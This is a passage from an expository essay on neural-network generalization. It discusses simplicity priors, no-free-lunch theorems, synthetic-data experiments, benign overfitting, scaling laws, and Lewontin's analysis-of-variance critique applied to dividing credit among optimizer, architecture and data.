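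Changing the starting weights may be a fat-handed intervention, because it can also change how training goes, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiment. Mingard's team has a partial answer. They predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find from a formula that does not mention SGD:

$$P(K \mid \text{training data}) \;\propto\; P(K)\,(1-\epsilon_K)^m$$

Here $P(K)$ is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity $K$, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\epsilon_K$ is the error of the functions of complexity $K$ closest to the target. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 random examples about once in 850 tries, and one that is wrong on 30% fits them about once in eight billion. The predictions reproduced the main features of what SGD found at both standard deviations and for several training set sizes, so a side effect on training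 is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

It is less clear that complexity is the property of the prior that matters. The chaotic regime also makes functions more sensitive to changes in a single input. For functions of binary inputs, sensitivity and Lempel-Ziv complexity tend to increase together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them raised the test error.

In the 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on images, using 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose when they increased the standard deviation of the initial weights and when they added layers, both of which push a network towards chaos. When they replaced a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks shrank. Raising the standard deviation and adding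 layers led to the same result, which is some evidence for a common cause, although the team did not match the strength of the bias across the two changes.

They claim to explain only why networks with so much capacity generalize at all, not how to improve a network that already generalizes. They also note that people don't normally use the strongly chaotic settings. They could not make the bias much stronger than it is at the usual setting, so they explored only settings where it is weaker.

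### When the target is not simple

A simplicity prior can also mislead. Suppose that in the training data, a function of two binary inputs outputs 0 for 00, 01 and 10. Two functions fit these data, the constant 0 and AND, which outputs 1 for 11. A learner that favours the constant is right about 11 if the target is the constant and wrong if it is AND. The reverse holds for a learner that favours AND, so averaged over the two targets, each learner is right about 11 half the time.

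The same argument works for any number of inputs. Whatever labels the 64 training patterns have, $2^{64}$ functions fit them, and for each remaining pattern exactly half of these functions output 1. So every learner's error on unseen patterns, averaged over all possible targets, is 50%. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorems, which Cullen Schaffer and David Wolpert published in the 1990s.

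A learner that beats guessing on simple targets must do worse than guessing on some others. Mingard and colleagues found this with the parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of input bits are 1. Networks trained on it could be wrong on more than half of the unseen inputs. On most complex targets, the difference from guessing can be too small to notice, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

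The theorems show that a simplicity prior can explain good performance only together with the premise that the target is simple by the same standard. The prior can still be useful, since nobody needs a learner that does well on average across all $2^{128}$ targets. In the experiments with binary inputs, the researchers chose the target, so they knew the premise was true.

For images, the evidence is indirect, because the premise is about how labels depend on the images and the available estimates describe only the images. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST digits vary in about 15 effective dimensions, although each has 784 pixels, and that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 35, although each has 3,072 numbers. These estimates would be the same if the labels were random.

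### Whether "simple" hides an assumption

Nearly everyone who explains generalization by a preference for simple functions also accepts that the data matter. The abstract of the 2025 paper, for example, lists structured data alongside the simplicity bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues nevertheless think many accounts make the premise about the data look like a familiar methodological principle, Occam's razor.

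1. Classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions, meaning its low capacity.
2. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of a single function, such as a small norm, smoothness or a short description.
3. No known theorem connects the simplicity of a single function to generalization.
4. So calling a trained network's function simple gives no reason to expect it to generalize. Someone who relies on the word is assuming, without argument, that simple functions suit the data.

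Restricting the size of a class of functions is different from preferring simple functions. If we list 1,000 of the $2^{128}$ functions at random before seeing any data, nearly all will be complex. If one of them fits 64 independently drawn examples perfectly, its test error is at most about 15%, with 95% confidence. A list of the 1,000 simplest functions would give the same limit, because the limit depends only on how many functions are on the list. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, calling the simplicity of the members "only incidental". A class of simple-looking functions can also have unlimited capacity. The sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter, but with a suitable $\alpha$ they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way.

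How simple a single function is also depends on the language used to describe it. Renaming the functions in a class can change the length of each function's description, but it does not change the capacity of the class.

Classical theory also makes assumptions, as a defender might reply, since by the no-free-lunch theorems no class of functions suits every target. Sterkenburg and colleagues agree, but point out that the theory's guarantee of a small generalization gap holds whether or not the class suits the target. If none of the 1,000 listed functions resembles the target, training error will be high, so we will notice the mismatch. A network that can fit any labels has zero training error whether or not its preference suits the data, so we can't detect a mismatch from training error.

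### The reply from bounds with a prior

The best reply denies premise 3. With a prior based on description length, the simple bound gives functions with shorter descriptions a smaller upper limit on test error, so it seems to connect a single function's simplicity to generalization. A textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offers this as a formal justification of Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg, in his paper on regularization, answers that the prior need not favour simple functions. Before seeing the data, we could swap the codes for a simple and a complex function, and the complex one's error limit would then be lower. The textbook later acknowledges that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The theorem gives a lower limit for functions favoured in advance, whether or not they are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues apply the same point to the compression bounds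 of Lotfi and colleagues, which are tight only if functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues expect this because real datasets are highly structured, which is the kind of assumption in question.

I think this answer succeeds against the claim that simplicity as such leads to generalization. It is less damaging to explanations that use the network's own prior, because the architecture and the starting weights fix that prior and nobody picks it to flatter simple functions. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a bound of this kind. Ignoring a small term for the confidence level, it implies

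$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln\!\left(1/P(S)\right)}{m}$$

where $P(S)$ is the probability that random weights fit all $m$ training examples. If random weights fit 64 examples once in a million tries, the limit is about 22%. If they fit no more often than coin flips would, the limit is 69%, which is useless when guessing gives 50%. Simplicity does not appear in the formula at all. What counts is how often random weights already agree with the data, and "simple" is at most a description of the data for which this happens often.

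Sterkenburg does defend one preference for simplicity that doesn't assume the world is simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose a learner has 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and is penalized for choosing from a larger class. If the best function first appears in the 25th class, the guarantee is about twice as tight as it would be without the penalty. If it first appears in the 100th, the guarantee is a few percent looser. If the learner ends up choosing from one of the last classes, that is also a sign that the ordering was a poor choice.

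An interpolating network does not obviously get this benefit, because the argument is for giving up some fit in exchange for simplicity. If 10% of the labels are pure noise, a network that fits them all has a generalization gap of at least ten percentage points however much data it is trained on, so no bound on the gap that shrinks towards zero with more data can apply to it. With clean labels, researchers could recover some warning of poor generalization by measuring the complexity of the trained network's function instead of its training error.

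### Filling the gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three ways to justify the missing premise and endorse none of them. The most ambitious is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen has proposed, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to accept such a general assumption as an explanation. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that we would then need independent evidence of the world's simplicity before using it to explain that success.

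Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to keep. These choices may leave patterns that a network can find. This seems plausible for CIFAR-10, where somebody chose ten classes of object, but less so for internet text, which developers sort much less.

The most modest option is to defend the preference one domain at a time. Damien Teney and colleagues argue that the usual simplicity bias comes from ReLU units and is close to ideal for classifying images, but not for tabular data. Batterman and Woodward's account of image statistics is also limited to one domain, though Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the two would call the structure they describe a kind of simplicity. This option means giving up hope of a general principle on a par with the classical theorems, but it yields claims that experimenters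 can test by changing the data, which seems a good trade.

### When the explanation is empty

Saying that networks generalize because they prefer functions that generalize explains nothing. Neither does saying that they generalize because their inductive bias suits the data, if the only evidence for this is that they generalize. Both resemble the answer of a candidate for a medical degree in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, when all we know about that power is that it causes sleep.

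Even the doctor's answer that opium has a "dormitive" power implies that the opium, and not the patient's expectations, brings on sleep. Similarly, saying that the bias lies in the architecture implies that other training methods would generalize too, which the experiments with random guessing tested. But it doesn't tell us which functions the network is biased toward. Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that we could describe almost any inductive bias as a preference for some kind of simplicity, because every bias narrows the possibilities. If "simple" is used that broadly, calling the bias a preference for simple functions would explain no more than calling opium dormitive.

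To avoid circular reasoning, a measure of simplicity must be calculable from the function alone, without the test labels. Researchers must also choose it before they see which networks generalize well. And it can't be defined by how often random weights produce a function, because "random weights favour simple functions" would then be true by definition.

Lempel-Ziv complexity meets these conditions, and under this measure the claim about random weights could have turned out false. A function of five binary inputs can be written as a string of 32 bits. The string that repeats 1001 eight times is very regular, yet it never appeared when Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million random networks, so its probability is probably below one in 30 million. This is consistent with the ceiling on $P(f)$, which limits how common complex functions can be but doesn't require every simple function to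 be common. A function can therefore be simple without being favoured by the network.

The measure still depends on a choice of language, because listing the inputs in another order would change the string and its complexity. Mingard and colleagues reply that a complicated order would itself take many bits to describe. Judging which orders are complicated already requires some standard of complexity. Kolmogorov complexities measured on any two general-purpose computers differ by at most a constant, but the constant can exceed the length of a 128-bit string.

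To explain generalization, a measure of complexity has to predict which functions a network will find and on which targets it will do well, but it doesn't have to be the only correct measure. For functions of binary inputs, several measures give similar answers, including the number of operations in a logical formula for the function and the function's sensitivity to changes in the input. For images, Mingard and colleagues used an estimate of how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed, and in 2023 they knew of no comparison between such measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Experimenters also don't control the complexity of the rule that connects a photograph to its label, so anyone who wants to vary that rule while keeping the network fixed has to construct the data.

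## Testing data structure with synthetic distributions

With synthetic data, the experimenter writes the procedure that generates the inputs and labels, and so decides how the inputs vary and what the labels depend on. Natural datasets don't allow this control. Handwritten digits, house numbers and animal photographs differ in how much the images vary, how many classes there are and how distinct the classes look. If a network does better on digits than on animals, any of these differences could be the reason.

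One candidate is intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe how the inputs vary. Pictures of a clock face may have 10,000 pixels each, but if only the time changes between pictures, one number determines the whole image and the intrinsic dimension is 1. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between neighbouring images. Doubling the search distance around an image finds about twice as many neighbours if the images lie along a line, and about four times as many if they lie on a surface.

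With one setting of their method, the estimated dimensions were 13 for MNIST, 26 for CIFAR-10 and 43 for ImageNet, although each ImageNet picture consists of 150,528 numbers. The best published test accuracies at the time fell as the estimates rose, from 99.84% to 99.37% to 88.55%. CIFAR-100 doesn't fit the pattern. Its estimated dimension was 23, slightly below that of CIFAR-10, but its best accuracy was only 93.51%. It also has a hundred classes instead of ten, and the comparison can't separate out how much of the difference comes from that.

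### Setting the dimension of generated images

To vary the dimension directly, Pope's team used BigGAN, a network trained to turn 128 random numbers into a realistic picture. Setting all but 16 of those numbers to zero means the pictures can vary in at most 16 independent ways. The team generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. They kept the image size, the architecture and the number of test images (1,700 per dataset) the same, and trained networks on increasingly large training sets until each network fitted all its training examples. Networks needed more examples to reach a given test error when more numbers were free.

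In a companion experiment, they left all 128 numbers free and resized the images to between 16 and 256 pixels a side. The number of pixels had little or no effect on how many examples the networks needed.

The experiment is good evidence that the number of free inputs to the generator affects generalization, but somewhat weaker evidence that intrinsic dimension does. The estimated dimension rose from 10.5 with 16 free inputs to 20.0 with 64, but stayed at 20.0 with 128, so the last two datasets may hardly have differed in dimension. Freeing more inputs also made the dogs more varied in appearance and may have made the two breeds harder to tell apart. Pope and colleagues list class separation as another possible influence on generalization. One could check whether dimension matters separately by comparing generalization on sets of pictures that differ in dimension but whose breeds a simple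 classifier separates equally well.

### Labels that depend on hidden coordinates

Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, introduced the hidden manifold model, which generates data simple enough to analyze mathematically. Each example starts as $D$ random numbers, called its hidden coordinates. Each of the $N$ pixels is a weighted sum of these coordinates, passed through a fixed function. A small fixed network, called the teacher, computes the label from the same coordinates. The network being trained receives only the pixels as input.

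Suppose there are two hidden coordinates and the fixed function replaces every positive sum by 1 and every negative sum by −1. Each pixel then records only which side of some line the hidden point lies on. A network can estimate the point's direction roughly from a few pixels and quite precisely from a thousand.

In the main comparison, the trained network and the teacher each had two hidden units, and the learning rate was fixed. For each of several values of $D$ from 25 to 200, Goldt's team varied $N$ and measured the test error once it had stopped improving. The error rose with $D/N$, roughly as their equations predicted. Based on earlier estimates of dimension, this ratio is about 0.018 for MNIST and 0.011 for CIFAR-10. The learning rate had very little effect on the final error, and making the trained network wider than the teacher helped only slightly.

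Adding pixels lowers the error in the hidden manifold model but made almost no difference in Pope's experiment. The two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Enlarging an image copies existing pixels, whereas each new pixel in the model is a new measurement of the hidden coordinates. The number of pixels is therefore ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, and its effect depends on where the extra pixels come from.

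The model also leaves out memorization, which is part of the original puzzle. Goldt's team used each training example only once, so their networks had no opportunity to memorize a training set. The results show how the data affect a network's error, but not why a network that has fitted every example still generalizes.

### Hierarchical data

Low dimension can't fully explain generalization on photographs. If a rule has no other structure, the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) points out that a dimension of about 50 would require more than $10^{20}$ examples. The paper studies a different property, hierarchy. For example, a portrait consists of a face, a body and a background, and the face consists of eyes, a nose and a mouth, which consist of edges.

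In their random hierarchy model, each class can appear as any of $m$ alternative groups of $s$ high-level features. Each of those features can appear as any of $m$ groups of $s$ lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The alternatives work like synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the class. The experimenter draws these generation rules at random and then keeps them fixed, and the network receives only the lowest-level features as input.

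Cagnetta's team varied $m$, $L$, the number of classes $n_c$ and the number of available features at each level. For each combination, they recorded how many examples a convolutional network with $L+1$ layers needed before its test error fell below a tenth of the guessing rate. The answer was close to

$$P^* = n_c\, m^L$$

The next table applies the formula to ten classes, ten synonyms and groups of two.

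| Levels | Features in each input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 million billion | 100,000 |

Networks with only two layers did far worse. In the two-level task, the number of examples they needed was proportional to the number of possible inputs.

The team also explained where the formula comes from. Because the rules are random, a given pair of low-level features in a given position appears slightly more often in some classes than in others. With ten features per level, ten classes, ten synonyms and three levels, these frequencies typically differ from the average by about 32%. In a small training set, chance variation hides these differences. That variation shrinks as the set grows, falling to 32% at 10,000 examples. At about that point, a network can begin to recognize synonyms,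 because they occur as often as each other within any class. Networks treated synonyms alike in their hidden layers only when trained on more examples than this.

If this explanation is right, removing the frequency differences should make the task much harder. Cagnetta and colleagues rebuilt the rules so that every low-level group occurred equally often in every class, without changing the hierarchy or the architecture. The deep networks then did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. So hierarchy alone is not enough for a deep network to generalize here, and the low-level features must also carry some information about the class on their own.

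This model and the pair of image experiments support different candidate explanations. For some settings, the model's hierarchy generates every possible combination of low-level features, so the data don't have low intrinsic dimension. Deep networks still learn from a small fraction of the data, so low dimension is not necessary for efficient learning.

The 2023 results came from experiments and approximate calculations, except for a proof about a simplified network. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) therefore treats the gap between deep and shallow networks as a conjecture and examines whether a deep network can provably exploit the hierarchy.

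### How variance is spread across directions

Another property of the data is its covariance spectrum, which lists the variance along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They considered the smallest-norm solution that fits the data exactly, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

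An exact fit has to store the noise in the labels somewhere in the weights. If there are many directions in which the data vary only a little, the solution can spread the noise thinly over them, and new inputs will hardly pick it up. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier, which stored noise in $w_2$ without harm, worked in a similar way. Bartlett's team made the condition exact with two measures of how many directions the variance is spread over. Writing the variances as $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, and leaving out the $k$ largest, these are

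$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1}+\lambda_{k+2}+\dots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2+\lambda_{k+2}^2+\dots}$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures simply count the remaining directions. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least as large as the number of examples $n$, ignoring a constant. The extra test error caused by noise is then roughly the variance of the noise multiplied by

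$$\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}$$

again ignoring constants. Suppose there are 100 examples and five main directions with variance 1. The remaining directions have a total variance of 1 in every row of the table, and only the way it is spread changes.

| Remaining directions | $k^*$ | Extra error, as a share of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with equal variance | 5 | About 0.06 |
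| 150 with equal variance | 5 | About 0.72 |
| Each with half the variance of the one before | None | At least a fixed share, however many examples there are |

In the last row, $r_k$ drops to 2 after the main directions and stays there, so it never reaches 100. The total variance outside the main directions also has to be small compared with the number of examples, or the model will fail to learn the true rule. The conditions are narrow when the number of directions is infinite and the distribution stays fixed as the training set grows. If the variances fall as $1/k^{\alpha}$ multiplied by a power of a logarithm, only $\alpha = 1$ works, and then only for some powers of the logarithm. When the number of directions is finite but much larger than the number of examples, adding a little noise of equal size in every direction is usually enough.

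For linear regression, Bartlett and colleagues proved both upper and lower bounds on the error, so anyone who knows the spectrum can predict whether fitting the noise will be harmful and how changing the spectrum would alter that. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends this work to binary classification and suggests that a similar spectrum is necessary there too. It also analyzes weight decay, which acts like extra variance in the minor directions. Neither result covers networks that learn their own features.

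### Altering photographs by degrees

Experimenters who find synthetic data too artificial can gradually alter real photographs instead. Pope et al. replaced randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 images with noise of dimension 256 to 2,560. The estimated dimension of the dataset rose from about 20 to about 136, and networks mostly needed more examples as it rose. But each CIFAR-10 image consists of only 3,072 numbers, so noise on this scale also hides much of the object. The networks might have needed more examples because less of the object was visible, rather than because the dimension was higher.

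Changing the image statistics step by step avoids some of this problem. One could replace each class of photographs with random images that match its average, then also its correlations between pairs of pixels, then also those among larger groups. If a network trained on photographs did as well on one of these copies as on real photographs, it would probably not be relying on anything the copy lacks. On Batterman and Woodward's account, groups of more than two pixels help distinguish cats from dogs, so the network should do worse on copies that match only the averages and pair correlations.

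The same copies could show which statistics a network learns first. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that a network first learns what is essentially a linear classifier. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) similarly claims that networks learn simple features of the data distribution before complicated ones. Goldt and colleagues saw a related pattern on their artificial data and on MNIST. Networks of every size first reached about the error of a network with a single hidden unit, and the larger ones improved further only later.

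Altered photographs keep nearly all the structure of the originals, but a single alteration can easily affect several properties at once. With synthetic data from the random hierarchy model, the experimenter knows exactly what changed, but the data may lack whatever matters most in photographs. Agreement between the two kinds of experiment would be better evidence than either alone.

### How possibly and how actually

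Philosophers of science distinguish a how-possibly explanation, which describes something that could have produced a phenomenon, from a how-actually explanation, which describes what did produce it. For example, an experiment could show that a floodlight at the right height makes a flagpole cast a shadow exactly as long as the one it has now. But if it is noon and the floodlight is off, the sun explains the actual shadow.

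On its own, an experiment on synthetic data gives a how-possibly explanation of generalization on photographs. It shows that a property affects test error in data the experimenter made. To conclude that the property has the same role in CIFAR-10, we also need to establish that CIFAR-10 has the property and that nothing else in CIFAR-10 makes it irrelevant.

Resemblance between real and synthetic data is weak support for these premises, because different procedures can produce the same behaviour. Goldt's team trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for a single pass through the data and counted how often they classified each image correctly. Some images were classified correctly by every network and others by none. Data from the hidden manifold model also had easy and hard examples, but data made of independent random numbers did not. Easy and hard examples still appeared when the team kept the structured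 inputs but made the labels depend on the pixels instead of the hidden coordinates. The comparison is therefore evidence that structure in the inputs matters, but it doesn't show which labelling rule is more like that of photographs.

A language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training text, a regularity called a scaling law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives such laws from Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few words are very common and most are rare, but it proves one step only for an artificial kind of text. Other researchers have obtained power laws from networks trained on random walks through a graph, although these data contain no explicit power law. Since so many procedures lead to a scaling law, reproducing one gives little reason to prefer any of them.

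Synthetic data are much better for refuting general claims, because one counterexample is enough. The random hierarchy model is a counterexample to the claim that networks can learn efficiently only from low-dimensional data, and its version without frequency differences is a counterexample to the claim that hierarchy is always enough for efficient learning. Both counterexamples hold even if photographs don't resemble the model.

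### Measuring the property in natural data

A how-possibly explanation is more convincing if researchers measure the property in natural data and use the measurement to predict how well networks will perform. The studies above do this to different degrees. Pope and colleagues measured the dimension of real datasets, but they predicted only how the datasets would rank in difficulty, and the results did not fully match that ranking. When they compared pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at the same image size, some learning curves crossed at small training sets, and the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their dimensions suggested.

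Cagnetta's team predicted how many examples a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. With ten classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, their formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose the numbers of levels and synonyms as "reasonable values" and didn't measure them. Two levels would give about 250 to 2,300 examples and four would give about 6,000 to 500,000, so the agreement depends heavily on that choice. They call the result a "plausible explanation" of why real tasks are learnable, which seems fair.

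*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) predicts how a kernel method's test error falls as the training set grows. It uses the measured covariance of real images and a breakdown of the labelling rule into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The predictions worked on SVHN, ImageNet and an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. For these kernel methods, this comes close to a how-actually explanation on photographs. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* warns that models which don't learn features often need many more examples than ordinary networks, so the result may not carry over to them.

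For language models, the most direct attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which measured two properties of text. The first is how much of the uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) more context could still remove. This falls roughly as $n^{-\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of preceding tokens a model already considers. The second is the strongest correlation between two tokens, which falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the distance between them.

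A model can exploit a correlation only if it stands out from chance variation in the training text, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P}$ for $P$ tokens. The most distant usable token is therefore about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$ places back. With that much context, the remaining removable loss is proportional to

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use every token within its reach. The team trained small transformers from scratch on TinyStories (children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

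| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Removable loss left after ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 65% |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 72% |

The measured learning curves agreed with both predictions over most of the range tested, and the team did not adjust any parameters to fit them. They also calculated how much text a model should need before it can use a token at a given distance. When they rescaled the curves for different distances accordingly, the curves roughly coincided, which is a more demanding test than matching a single slope.

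Counting words can't give a reliable estimate of $\gamma$, so the team estimated it from the losses of the trained models. This is partly circular, but they got similar values from several architectures, including a method that only looks up matching passages in the training text. TinyStories was written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so only one of the two texts is natural. The two predicted exponents differ by about one and a half standard errors, which makes it hard to tell whether the slope changes with the text as the theory predicts. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current systems can use more than 100,000.

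The study also compared two texts without altering either, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ might predict the slope only because some other feature of language affects all three. Under the theory, raising $\beta$ from 0.88 to 1.1 in TinyStories while leaving $\gamma$ unchanged should lower the exponent from 0.185 to about 0.148, and ten times as much text should then leave 71% of the removable loss instead of 65%.

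Editing the text, for example by shuffling its sentences, would probably change both $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The test could still work, because the theory predicts a slope for every combination of the two. An experimenter could shuffle the sentences, measure both properties again, and train new models on the shuffled text. If the slope moved to the new value of $\gamma/(2\beta)$, and did so again after a different kind of edit, it would be hard to argue that these properties are only correlated with the real cause.

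## Dividing credit among optimizer, architecture and data

Shuffling a text's sentences changes only the data, and replacing gradient descent with random guessing changes only the optimizer. The effects measured in such experiments can be added up to divide credit for generalization, such as half to architecture, a third to data and the rest to gradient descent, only if the causes don't interact. This means that changing one has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

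### Four invented networks

Suppose an experimenter classifies photographs using two architectures and two ways of finding the weights, and every network fits its training set perfectly. The test accuracies below are invented.

| Network | Gradient descent | Random sampling | Gain from gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Fully connected | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

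Switching the worst network, at 55%, to both gradient descent and convolution gains 35 points. If we switch to gradient descent first, it adds 5 points and convolution then adds 30. If we switch to convolution first, it adds 15 points and gradient descent then adds 20. Gradient descent therefore accounts for 14% or 57% of the improvement, depending on the order, and nothing about the networks makes either order the right one. Fifteen of the 35 points appear only when both changes are present, and splitting them equally would be only a convention.

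The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, used the building of a wall to illustrate when credit can be divided among causes. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't tell us who did more. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, at a time when the psychologist Arthur Jensen was using the heritability of IQ to argue about what schooling could achieve.

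Credit can sometimes be divided among causes. Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1988), asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, another gives the electrical force from the charges, and the forces add. If gravity alone would produce an acceleration of 3 and electricity alone 1 in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 4, and gravity supplies three quarters of it. The order in which we add the forces doesn't matter, and the division depends only on that particle and its surroundings. We can't divide credit for a network's accuracy this way, because no comparable law gives the accuracy that gradient descent would produce without an architecture.

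### Shares of the variance

Researchers often ask about variation instead. Among many networks with different accuracies, how much of the difference goes with the optimizer? The analysis of variance splits each network's distance from the average into parts:

$$Y - m = (A - m) + (O - m) + I + e$$

Here $Y$ is the network's accuracy, $m$ is the average over all the networks, $A$ is the average for its architecture and $O$ is the average for its optimizer. The interaction $I$ is the part those averages don't account for, and $e$ is chance variation between runs, which the invented numbers don't include. If the experimenter trains equal numbers of all four kinds, $m$ is 68.75. The best network is 21.25 points above that, with 11.25 from architecture, 6.25 from the optimizer and 3.75 from the interaction. Each part's share of the variance is its square, averaged over all the networks and divided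 by the total variance.

The next table keeps the same four accuracies and changes only how many networks of each architecture the experimenter trains. The experimenter trains half of each group with gradient descent.

| Networks trained | Architecture's share | Optimizer's share | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half convolutional | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| 90% convolutional | 33% | 63% | 4% |
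| 90% fully connected | 74% | 17% | 8% |

Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" because its results depend on the population and environments studied. Even when a trait has a heritability of 1 in some population, meaning that genes account for all the variation, a simple change in the environment can alter the trait completely. Likewise, in a laboratory where everyone uses gradient descent, the optimizer accounts for none of the variance in generalization, even if the networks would do badly without it.

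Removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. When 90% of the networks are fully connected, the variance is about 61. If the laboratory then uses only convolutional networks, architecture no longer varies, but the variance rises to 100 because the optimizer matters more for those networks.

Jeremy Freese, in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006), wrote that several of Lewontin's points remained under-appreciated, and machine learning has its own examples. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed experiments that two AI agents had chosen and run to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in the score, but 50% when Li took ten runs from each architecture instead of the unequal numbers the agents had chosen. On a second collision dataset, architecture accounted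 for 75%, including 27 percentage points from the interaction between two of its components, and a different component performed best. The 75% is a rough figure because that comparison used only 31 runs.

The credit given to a measured property of a network can also depend on what else varies. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), the norm of the weights accounts for 80% of the variation in generalization in one comparison across datasets, but for 1% when the architectures vary too.

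### A second dataset

Suppose the experimenter shuffles the pixels, using the same rearrangement for every photograph, and repeats the experiment. The fully connected networks do as well as before, because each first-layer unit takes every pixel as input and the order of the pixels makes no difference. The convolutional networks do much worse, because their filters detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. These results are also invented.

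| Network | Photographs, gradient descent | Photographs, random sampling | Shuffled pixels, gradient descent | Shuffled pixels, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 90% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Fully connected | 60% | 55% | 60% | 55% |

On shuffled pixels the order of the architectures reverses, and the fully connected network is 10 points better with either training method. Gradient descent is 5 points better with either architecture. The effects add, like the forces on Sober's particle, so here "gradient descent contributes 5 points" is a definite claim. Its share of the variance still depends on the mix of architectures, and is 20% if half the networks are fully connected and 41% if 90% are.

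Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance can reveal how causes work when their effects add, but warns against assuming that they add because the interaction looks small in one range of conditions. Someone who had seen only shuffled images would expect a 5-point gain from gradient descent on photographs too, and would be off by 15 points for the convolutional network.

He recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. For example, he plots the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Many of the lines cross, so which chromosome is better depends on the temperature. The table of eight accuracies is a norm of reaction for networks. It shows the effect of changing the optimizer, the architecture or the data from any starting point, which percentages of credit don't show.

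Optimizer, architecture and data also interact in real networks. Gradient descent's advantage over guessing grew with width in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and mostly shrank with more training data in Pakman and colleagues' experiments. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared finite networks on CIFAR-10 with kernel methods that calculate what an infinitely wide network of the same architecture would predict. The kernels beat finite fully connected networks, but lost to finite convolutional networks that average their final features over the whole image.

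Lee's team tested every change to training on every architecture. A large learning rate added about 1 point to the fully connected network and about 5 to a convolutional network without the averaging step. When the weights were scaled another way, which lets the networks express exactly the same functions, the large learning rate added about 2 points to the fully connected network and almost nothing to the convolutional one. *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) cites a later result in which infinitely wide fully connected networks overtake finite ones as the training set grows, so which network does better can also depend on the amount of data.

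### A crossed experiment

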